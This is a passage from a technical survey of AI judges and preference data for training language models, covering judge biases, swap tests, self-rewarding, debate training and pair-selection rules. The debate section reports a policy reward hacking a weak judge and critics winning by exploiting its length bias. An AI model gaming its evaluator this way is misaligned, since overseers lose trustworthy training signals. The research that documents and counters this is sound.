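Length is harder to detect, because reversing the order does not expose it. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. (Some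 of the 74% may have been deserved, since a longer summary has room for more facts.)

A judge that rates responses one at a time can also miss a difference between two responses by giving both the same rating. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges rate responses from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely rating was the same for both responses on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and GPT-4o's on 17%. A team then has to discard those pairs or pick a winner arbitrarily.

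### Large judges on close pairs

Position bias persists in large models. After Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths, swapping the order of the responses flipped their judges' verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, had the highest rate, and GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before it answers, had the lowest.

The summaries paired in the Guardian study were much more alike than those in the PaLM 2 test, where Lee and colleagues had kept only summaries on which human raters expressed a confident preference. The Guardian summaries all came from capable models and were near-paraphrases of one another, with an average embedding similarity of about 0.87 and winners only about a word longer than losers. No people rated them, so we don't know how close they were in quality. A flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge, and a rate from one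 dataset does not carry over to another.

Embedding similarity did not predict which verdicts would flip. It averaged 0.876 for pairs whose verdicts flipped and 0.868 for pairs whose verdicts were stable. A team therefore cannot use embeddings to find the comparisons its judge will get wrong, and has to run each comparison in both orders.

The direction of the bias also changed with the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary printed next to the article, whether that was the first or the second. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a flip rate of 53% with the article first and 33% with the summaries first. GPT-5-mini did better with the article first, at 27% against 49%. Trying both layouts on a few hundred pairs and keeping the one with the lower flip rate is an easy way to improve a judge.

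### What the swap test buys

Suppose a judge chooses by position on 56% of pairs and is right on 80% of the rest, roughly like the smallest PaLM 2. If it judges each pair once, in random order, it is right on 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.8, or 63% of pairs. A swap test judges each pair in both orders and keeps only the pairs where the same response wins both times. This leaves 44% of the pairs, with labels that are 80% accurate, and takes twice as many calls.

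Of 1,000 pairs, single calls give 632 correct labels and 368 wrong ones, a surplus of 264 correct labels. The swap test keeps 352 correct and 88 wrong labels, which leaves the same surplus. It removes 280 lucky guesses and 280 unlucky ones, so the average training signal stays the same but is less noisy.

Information theory puts both effects on one scale. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, a label that is right with probability $q$ carries

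$$I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits, which is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for a coin flip. The table compares the weak judge with one like the largest PaLM 2, which follows position on 18% of pairs and is right on 84% of the rest.

| Judge and procedure | Pairs labelled | Label accuracy | Bits per pair | Bits per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, one call | 100% | 63% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
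| Weak judge, swap test | 44% | 80% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Strong judge, one call | 100% | 78% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong judge, swap test | 82% | 84% | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With the weak judge, the swap test yields slightly more information per call than judging each pair once. Its advantage grows when generating pairs also costs money. If a pair costs as much as one call, the swap test yields about 60% more information for the same money. With the strong judge, a second call is more useful on a new pair than on one already judged. A team with such a judge can run the swap test on only a sample of pairs, to measure how often the order of the responses decides the verdict.

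All this assumes that the two responses are shown in random order. When the smallest PaLM 2 chose by position, it almost always chose the second response. If a team had always listed one model's responses second, the labels would have been consistently biased towards that model instead of just noisy.

### Using the judge's probabilities

The calculation above treats flipped verdicts as worthless, but they can still be informative if the judge's probabilities are available. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The swap test drops this pair because the two verdicts contradict each other. The average is still 65% for A, because the judge favoured A more strongly in the first order than it favoured the other response in the second.

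Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two ways of combining a judge's results from both orders of a response pair. Llama-3.1-8B chose between responses on RewardBench or declared a tie, which earned half a point. It scored 56.7% when its verdicts from the two orders were combined, and 73.1% when its probabilities were averaged across the orders before deciding.

The same idea repairs tied ratings. Suppose a judge rates two responses and puts most of its probability on a score of 7 both times:

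| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.7 |

The top scores tie, but the averages favour A. On pairs where the top scores tied, the average picked the right response 69% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 72% for GPT-4o. Across all judges, prompts and tests, averaging beat using the top score in 92 of 120 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%, and nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties.

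A finer scale did little to reduce ties when comparisons still used only the judge's most probable score. Moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale left Llama-3.1-8B with ties on 24% of pairs and raised GPT-4o's tie rate from 17% to 20%.

Averaging takes no extra compute when a judge's probabilities are visible, as they are for any model a team runs itself. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not train a model on the resulting labels, so the benefit for training is inferred from better accuracy. A team can also keep the averaged probability as a soft label, as Lee and colleagues did.

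### Reasoning, criteria and permission to tie

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict has had mixed results. Lee and colleagues found that it raised agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that it often made judges that rate responses less accurate. After writing out its reasoning, a judge puts nearly all its probability on one score, so averaging over the possible scores does less to separate responses. With averaged scores, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.3% to 72.7% on RewardBench when it reasoned first.

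Small judges that choose directly between two responses are an exception. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, Prometheus-2-7B scored 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without. Reasoning may matter less for newer models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested current judges on an accuracy classification task and found almost no difference on ambiguous items between default reasoning effort (64.2%) and low effort (64.5%). Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on those items from 61.8% to 66.3%.

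Allowing ties can make a judge less consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, the share of pairs whose verdicts conflicted between the two response orders rose in six of eight settings. Reversals became rarer, but many pairs now had a winner in one order and a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", yet its conflict rate with the article first still rose from 53% to 70%, so the extra option had changed how it chose between the two responses.

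A list of criteria, or rubric, did not help by itself either. When the judge had to pick a winner, asking separately about consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency raised the conflict rate in seven of eight settings. Conflicts fell when the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries on each criterion, then compared them with "Equal" available. For every judge and layout, this combination reduced conflicts by 44% to 65% relative to criterion-by-criterion judging without the analysis or the "Equal" option.

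Much of this improvement came from agreeing on ties. Under the combined procedure, 51% to 67% of comparisons ended in "Equal" both times, and only 9% to 29% had the same winner both times. A team using it to build preference pairs would therefore discard most comparisons. That is the right outcome if the summaries were equally good, but nobody can check this without human ratings. Conflicts were most frequent on informativeness, the criterion that depends most on content, with a median of 43% against 4% for fluency.

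A reference answer is a more reliable aid where one exists. A program can check mathematics with known answers or code with tests, so no judge is needed to assess correctness. In an experiment on debate described below, training on checked answers reached 77.3% accuracy, while training on a judge's verdicts peaked at 72.6%.

### How well current judges do

Benchmarks with many easy pairs overstate a judge's ability. JudgeBench and RM-Bench are harder. *FastGuide* (2026) describes JudgeBench as pairing a correct answer with a subtly wrong one from the same model, and RM-Bench as testing whether a judge gives a small but decisive error more weight than style. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.5% on the original RewardBench, 73.6% on RM-Bench and 63.1% on JudgeBench. The RewardBench score alone would have badly overstated the model's accuracy on close pairs.

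Llama-3.3-70B is now an old model, and newer models less than half its size can be strong judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested several open-weight models, from 24 billion parameters to the much larger Kimi-K3, on existing preference datasets. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the judge agreed with the dataset's label.

| Judge | PPE-BoK | HelpSteer2 | SHP | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
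| Kimi-K3 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.6 | 76.4 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 78.6 | 76.2 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 54.5 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 73.9 |

On PPE-BoK, where correctness determines the label, the weakest of the four judges scored near chance and the other three scored close together. On SHP, which takes its labels from Reddit votes, all four scored within about three points of one another. On Nectar, which GPT-4 labelled, the judge that scored lowest on PPE-BoK scored highest.

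A low score can therefore mean that the judge and the labellers applied different standards. *JudgeProfile* also reports accuracy after a reweighting step that steers a judge towards a given set of preferences. This step raised Kimi-K3's accuracy on Nectar from 60.5% to 75.2% without using a stronger model. Before replacing a judge, a team should read some of the disagreements to check whether the judge missed an error or applied a different standard.

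Some comparisons are hard even for good judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, accuracy was about 97% on items where the labels nearly agreed and about 64% on ambiguous ones. A training set chosen for its close pairs will contain more ambiguous items.

### Trained judges and panels

Training a model specifically to judge does not guarantee a better judge. *JudgePanel* found that specialized judges did not consistently beat general models, and that most of them had position bias. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, scored 56.5% on JudgeBench. Llama-3.3-70B, which is more than twice the size but has no specific training as a judge, scored higher.

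*JudgePanel*'s own method uses reinforcement learning with several rewards to train one compact model to reproduce a panel's deliberation. On all four of the paper's benchmarks, this model gave the most stable verdicts when the order of the responses was reversed, and it outperformed 70-billion-parameter models five times its size. The type of training evidently matters a great deal, and anyone choosing a ready-made judge should look at swap-test results as well as accuracy.

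Using several separate judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 78% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, and the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy. Sampling one judge repeatedly is close to the second case, and Lee and colleagues found that averaging several lines of reasoning from the same model made its labels worse.

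Different models often disagree. In the Guardian study, agreement between judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though their overall rankings of the summarizers were similar. A panel could therefore help, but without human labels the study cannot show that the majority would have been right.

### Small models as their own judges

The cheapest judge is the model in training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) gives the model a list of written principles, has it criticize and revise its own answers, and then has a model choose the better of two answers according to those principles. The original work used a model with about 52 billion parameters.

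*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B. The share of harmful requests that got past the model's defences fell from 71% to 42%, but its helpfulness score also fell, by 9.8%. The final model tended to repeat polite closing sentences over and over, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revisions it had learned from. The model critiqued its own responses, but GPT-4o labelled the preference pairs, so the experiment does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model can act as its own judge.

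Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only the self-criticism. They took four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, disabled their tendency to refuse, and gave them 90 harmful requests. The two models built on Llama removed much of the harm from their answers. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to notice the harm in theirs, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

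Yet all four did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. Choosing between two responses is more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing open-ended criticism, so these models might label pairs better than they criticize them. But the direct evidence comes from an older model, LLaMA-7B, whose harmlessness labels in the RLCD experiments produced a reward model that did worse than guessing.

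Self-rewarding training repeats the same kind of self-judgement, so errors in one round affect the next. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found that small models were poor at rating responses when asked to. They instead used DPO's implicit reward, ranking five responses to each prompt by how much more likely each was under the current model than under the original. Even so, Llama-2 got much worse over two rounds of training with hard labels.

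Their remedy compares the current model's ranking with the ranking from the model one round earlier. Five responses form ten pairs, and if the two models agree on the order of eight, the consistency for that prompt is 0.8. Averaging over all prompts gives $C$, which softens the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+)$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the current model's best and worst responses. With $C = 0.8$, training treats each label as 80% likely to be right. The results below are average accuracies on five tests of reasoning and knowledge after two rounds.

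| Training | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only, before self-rewarding | 49.35 | 80.24 |
| Self-rewarding with hard labels | 40.08 | 80.71 |
| Labels softened by a hand-picked amount | 49.95 | 81.29 |
| CREAM | 50.51 | 83.37 |
| External reward model, with help from the tests' labels | 59.35 | 82.12 |

For Llama-2, almost all of CREAM's advantage over hard labels comes simply from softening the labels, and measuring the consistency adds half a point. The model still ends up barely better than it was before self-rewarding, while better labels from an external reward model add ten points. For Llama-3, measuring the consistency adds two points, and CREAM does better than the external reward model.

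The algorithm applies the same $C$ to every pair, although Wang, He and colleagues present the method as a way to learn less from doubtful pairs. It therefore reduces trust in the judge overall without singling out the comparisons the judge cannot make. Consistency is also weak evidence of correctness, because two successive versions of a model share most of their mistakes. CREAM's models still ranked no more than 70% of pairs correctly.

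### A critic for the judge

A judge that is good enough at the start can become too weak as the policy improves and learns which errors the judge misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The rewards kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell.

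In debate training, the same policy also plays a critic, which argues against the solution before the judge decides. If the judge supports the solution in six of eight samples, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25, so the critic benefits from exposing errors that the judge would otherwise miss. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same throughout training. The policy's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, which closed 45% of the gap to training on checked answers.

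Stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a team without known answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. It therefore needs a judge that stays reliable however long training runs.

Debate also gave the critic a chance to mislead the judge. In early runs, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalizing critiques over a limit of at most 150 words, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a complicated error. They used the verdicts directly as rewards, so a natural next test is whether a trained critic would improve labels for a fixed set of preference pairs.

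### Easy pairs before doubtful ones

Even a good judge's errors concentrate on close pairs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, had Llama-3.3-70B label summaries for which human raters had recorded their confidence, and its accuracy fell as the raters became less sure. Their method puts such pairs at the end of reward model training, in four equal stages:

1. Both responses come from contrasting prompts, as in RLCD, so one should be clearly better.
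2. An ordinary response is paired with one from the negative prompt.
3. A response from the positive prompt is paired with an ordinary one.
4. Both responses are ordinary samples, and the judge labels them.

Only the last quarter of the data needs a judge. For the middle stages, GPT-4o's judgments contradicted the assumed order in 11% to 15% of pairs when Gemma-1-2B wrote the responses, but in only 1% to 3% when Qwen2.5-32B wrote them. The method therefore suits models that can follow a request to answer well or badly.

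With Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o preferred the final policy to the base model in 93% of comparisons on harmlessness, 95% on helpfulness and 92% on summaries. Training only on judge-labelled samples gave 88%, 90% and 85%. The gain depended on the order of the stages, since shuffling them gave 86%, 87% and 85%, and reversing them gave 80%, 82% and 81%.

It is less clear why order matters so much. A wrong label on a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly gets nearly full gradient weight, so saving the noisiest labels for last could just as easily have done harm. It may have helped because training then ends on ordinary samples, which resemble what the policy will write, whereas the reversed order ends on deliberately good and bad answers. Lin and colleagues say that the effect of hard pairs and label noise needs more study.

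### When a stronger judge is worth the cost

A stronger judge gives better labels on close pairs, but better labels do not always produce a better model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked whether a strong model could be more useful for writing answers to imitate than for judging pairs. In the usual pipeline of the time, a base model first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained with DPO on preferences from GPT-4. For nearly every base model, the DPO step raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than ten points.

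Sharma and colleagues then skipped the preferences and had each base model imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. This matched or beat the full pipeline every time. When the model had already imitated GPT-4, adding GPT-4's preferences changed little. GPT-4 also scored the benchmark, which should have favoured models trained on its preferences. They found a similar result with Claude in the same roles. They conclude that AI feedback helps substantially only when the base model is strong and the judge is more capable than the teacher that wrote the SFT answers.

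Part of the explanation may be how they built the pairs. Each pair had one response from the teacher and one from the student, because this worked better than using two student samples. As the previous section explained, training a student to prefer another model's responses to its own is at first much the same as imitation. If the student has already imitated GPT-4, it has little left to learn from such pairs, however well the judge labels them.

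The finding also applies only when a better teacher exists. The judge in the debate study solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and reached 72.6% using only the judge's verdicts. Imitating the judge's answers would probably not have achieved this. A frontier model has no stronger teacher to copy, but feedback from a weaker judge can still improve it as long as the judge's verdicts stay reliable.

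Other experiments have given conflicting results on how much label accuracy matters. Lee and colleagues trained one summarization policy on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model and another on labels from the smallest, which was the same size as the policy. People preferred the first policy to the SFT model 71% of the time and the second 68% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjusting for length, both rates were 59%. The reward model trained on the smallest model's labels agreed with 66.4% of held-out human preferences, slightly more than the judge's 62.7%, probably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out over many pairs.

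In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a more careful labelling procedure raised win rates by one to six points across three base models. For Geng and colleagues' pairs, which came from two sizes of model, labels from GPT-4o did no better than always preferring the larger model's response.

These results are consistent if a judge's value depends on which errors it removes. More data can compensate for random errors. By the earlier rule for noisy labels, a judge that is right 63% of the time needs between four and five times as many pairs as one that is right 78% of the time. If prompts are plentiful and each pair costs a tenth as much with the weaker judge, including the cost of generating the responses, the weaker judge may be the better choice. Raising accuracy from 78% to 84% reduces the number of pairs needed by only about a third.

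Collecting more pairs reinforces labelling errors that follow length, style or a shared blind spot. A stronger judge that doesn't share these errors is therefore worth using even at a high price. To find out whether its judge makes such errors, a team can have careful people label a few hundred of its own close pairs, run the current and stronger judges on them with the responses in both orders, and check whether the mistakes favour one length, style or source. The team should also train the student by SFT on the stronger model's answers to the same prompts, to check whether training on the better labels gives a better result.

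## Choosing which pairs to keep

Even in a well-labelled dataset, some pairs are not worth training on. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on different subsets of UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 81.0% after training on all of UltraFeedback, 82.9% with 2,000 random pairs, and 91.7% with the best selection of 2,000. It fell to 25.8% with the worst 2,000, in which a reward model scored the chosen response furthest below the rejected one.

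Most selection rules follow one of four procedures.

| Rule | Procedure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest explicit margin | Score both responses and keep the pairs with the widest gap | A reward model or judge |
| Smallest implicit margin | Measure how strongly a language model favours the chosen response and keep the pairs where it does so least | Log-probabilities of both responses, usually under two models |
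| Combination | Compute both margins, then add or subtract them | All of the above |
| Penalty for irrelevant differences | Divide the explicit margin by a distance between the two responses and keep the highest ratios | A reward model, a text comparison and log-probabilities under the reference model |

Some researchers use these rules to choose two of many responses to the same prompt, and others use them to choose pairs from a finished dataset. A rule that works for one purpose may fail for the other, because choosing among pairs from different prompts also changes which prompts remain.

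Since DPO's own implicit margin starts at zero, each method substitutes another measure. Huang and colleagues use SimPO's average log-probability per token. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) takes the margin from another model already trained with DPO. Deng and colleagues train a small model on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset and use its margins. The differences between these measures matter when their results conflict.

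### The best and worst of many samples

Teams with many responses to a prompt usually pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the alternatives on two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they had tuned with SFT and one instruction-tuned by the model's developer. Each of the four models wrote 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them.

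For each prompt, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They then picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so each model had 21 possible datasets. They trained a separate policy with DPO on each dataset, for a total of 84 policies.

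Pairing a response at $\mu+2\sigma$ with one at $\mu-2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 23.75% before training to 48.18%. The narrower pair of $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu+\sigma$ reached only 34.63%. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave 45.23% with 5 samples per prompt and 46.88% with 20, but only 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400.

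A repeat with 400 samples shows where the damage comes from. The figures are length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42 | – |

When the highest-scoring response is the chosen one, any rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$ up to the mean gives 48% to 49%. The "sweet spot" is therefore wide, and which rejected response does best within it depends partly on chance. In the 200-sample experiment, replacing the response at $\mu+2\sigma$ with the highest-scoring one changed the result by 0.06 points.

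Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results from pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses to overfitting. These pairs produced the lowest training loss but a poorer model, while the loss on pairs with the smallest score gaps hardly fell. Xiao and colleagues also argue theoretically that the gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ normally distributed scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so with enough samples the term $\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ saturates and the model learns little from the pair.

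That argument treats the reward model's scores as part of DPO's loss, which contains only implicit margins. It also implies that pairs with similar score gaps should perform similarly. If the scores are roughly symmetric, pairing the highest response with one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gives about the same gap as pairing one at $\mu+2\sigma$ with the lowest, yet the first pairing scored 49.09% and the second 39.35%. The lowest-scoring response seems to be the problem. The worst of 400 samples is likely to be an unusual failure that the policy quickly learns to avoid, after which the pair's gradient weight is small. That would also explain the low training loss, which does not establish overfitting without a measurement on held-out pairs.

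The practical rule that Xiao and colleagues recommend is simple:

1. Sample $n$ responses to a prompt and score them all.
2. Use the highest-scoring response as the chosen one.
3. Draw five of the responses at random and use the lowest-scoring of those as the rejected one.

They describe step 3 as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. The lowest of five samples from a normal distribution is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but judging by the table, this difference seems to matter little. Raising $n$ from 5 to 200 improved the rule's results for all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. Results with a second reward model, Skywork, also rose before levelling off.

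Drawing more samples gives a modest gain. Pairing the highest-scoring of 400 responses with the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 49.1%, against 45.2% for pairing the best and worst of five in the same study. But the SimPO paper had reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, and the gain over that stronger baseline is only 0.9 points.

### Moderate margins and good responses

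He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, also found that pairs with the widest score gaps are not the best to train on, using a fixed scale instead of each prompt's own distribution. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rate responses from 0 to 9, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on 30,000 pairs at a time. Pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 gave an average benchmark score 1.29 points higher than pairs with a margin of 1, and 5.42 points higher than pairs with a margin of 4 or more.

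The level of the scores mattered more than the gap between them. With the same mix of margins, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that better chosen responses help, although here the rejected responses were better too. Part of the advantage may come from the prompts. A prompt with no response scoring above 6 is probably hard, so a threshold of 8 also removes the tasks that the models do worst.

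The rules added less when He and colleagues introduced them one after another in a dataset of 14,000 pairs. Selecting for moderate margins raised the average by 0.45 points, selecting for high scores added another 1.36, and keeping prompts on which different models' responses had similar scores added 1.07. That last rule is compatible with a margin of 2 or 3. For example, scores of 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a variance of 1.04, below the limit of 1.5, and the highest and lowest are still 3 points apart.

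The choice of scorer also affects any rule based on explicit margins. A Skywork reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0, yet pairs built from Llama's ratings produced a policy that scored 1.4 points higher on average. A high benchmark score is therefore not enough reason to trust a reward model's margins.

### Subtracting what the policy already knows

Huang and colleagues' "alignment potential" combines the two margins to estimate how much a policy can still learn from a pair. Write $m_r$ for the explicit margin and $m_\pi$ for the implicit one. The metric starts from the distance between them, which disappears at the policy's optimum:

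$$M_1 = |m_r - m_\pi|$$

DPO only ever pushes $m_\pi$ upwards. If it already exceeds $m_r$, further training on the pair moves it away from the target, so the pair should get a low score. Huang and colleagues therefore drop the absolute value:

$$M_+ = m_r - m_\pi$$

The mislabelled pair from Huang and colleagues described earlier shows that this version favours wrong labels. Its prompt summarizes the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and says to write "No answer" if the summary does not include the term. The summary leaves it out, so "No answer" is correct, but another response is labelled as preferred. The pair has $m_r = 6.2$ and $m_\pi = -5.5$, so $M_+$ is 11.7, and a rule that keeps the highest-scoring pairs would select it.

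Their final version compares the sizes of the two margins and ignores their signs:

$$M_{AP} = |m_r| - |m_\pi|$$

The Zulu pair now scores $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the rule will probably drop it. The table shows how the two versions treat the same explicit margin under three policies.

| Policy's view of the pair | $m_r$ | $m_\pi$ | $M_+$ | $M_{AP}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
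| Agrees with the label | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Undecided | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Disagrees with the label | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

Alignment potential favours pairs on which the reward model is confident and the policy is undecided. It treats confident disagreement as a probable label error. To test this, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 1,000 pairs from the top tenth under each version, and its judgements matched the labels more often for the pairs selected with $M_{AP}$.

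They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. Selecting pairs by alignment potential raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, compared with selecting a random 40%. It also did better than selecting by either margin alone. That comparison did not include $M_+$, so it does not show how much of the gain came from discarding disagreements.

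The two margins have different scales, so applying the formula involves an arbitrary choice of how to weight them. Huang and colleagues divide each margin by its standard deviation and multiply the implicit one by a weight, which they set between 0.5 and 5 depending on the experiment. With a weight near zero, the rule reduces to picking the largest explicit margin, and with a very large weight, the smallest implicit one. They also prove that picking the pairs with the greatest distance to cover cuts the number of training steps by more than half. But the proof uses $M_1$ and the true rewards, so it does not apply to the noisy labels that led them to $M_{AP}$.

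The benefit can also depend on the training loss. A further experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct added 10,000 pairs to a starting set of 10,000. With SimPO, the model scored 43.8% when the added pairs were selected from rewritten prompts using alignment potential, and 35.8% when they came from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, the scores were 42.8% and 42.7%.

### When disagreement marks a lesson

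A policy can also disagree with a label because the policy is wrong. Suppose the policy is confident that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa, and the reward model is equally confident in the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa. The pair's alignment potential is then zero, so the rule discards it, even though it would correct a factual error.

Which explanation is likelier depends on the accuracy of the two models. If the reward model ranks a pair correctly with probability $a$ and the policy with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, then the odds that the label is right when they disagree are

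$$\frac{a\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-a)}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.55$, the label is right in 88% of disagreements, so discarding them removes mostly correctly labelled pairs. With $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.9$, the label is right in only 25%. Discarding disagreements therefore makes sense only where the policy is more accurate than the reward model.

That condition often fails. Huang and colleagues use average log-probability per token as the measure of a policy's preference, but in Chen and colleagues' test it ranked pairs only slightly better than chance. It measures how expected a text is, not how good it is. In the Zulu example, the prompt contains the words "No answer", which makes that response likely whether or not it is correct. Confident disagreements may be more reliable than average ones, as GPT-4's verdicts suggest, but the policy's most persistent bad habits will also produce confident disagreements.

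HyPO, described earlier, takes the opposite approach and gives more weight to pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly. To choose between the two approaches, a team can set aside the pairs with large margins that contradict their labels and have a stronger judge, a person or a test check a few hundred of them. If most of the labels are right, those pairs belong in the training set.

### Pairs that another model finds hard

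Qi and colleagues select pairs by implicit margin alone. They used a Llama 3 8B DPO model and the SFT model it was trained from to calculate the margin for every pair in four datasets. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins and trained a different model, Tülu 3 SFT, on them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Dataset | Selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
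|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

Models trained on the selected pairs scored about one point higher than models trained on random pairs. On Skywork, even training on a random tenth of the data gave better results than training on all of it, so some of the selected pairs' advantage over the full dataset comes from using less data. Selection also saved time. On Skywork, computing the margins and training on the selected tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

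For reward models, the selected tenth beat a random tenth on RewardBench for all four datasets, but the full data scored higher overall for three of them. The largest drop was in reasoning with Skywork, where accuracy fell from 83.5% with all pairs to 61.4% with the selected tenth and 63.4% with a random tenth. Careful selection did not prevent the drop caused by cutting the data.

Qi and colleagues justify their rule by the gradient weight, but they compute that weight for the model used for selection rather than the one being trained. A better argument for the rule is that if a model still cannot separate the two responses in a pair after DPO, the pair contains something the model did not learn from its other training pairs.

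The rule also ranks pairs by signed margin, so it first keeps those with the most negative margins, which the selecting model ranks incorrectly. These include both hard and mislabelled pairs. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on such pairs alone and got poor results. The figures are win rates judged by GPT-4, using 2,000 pairs in every row except the last. TL;DR is a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

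| Selection | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
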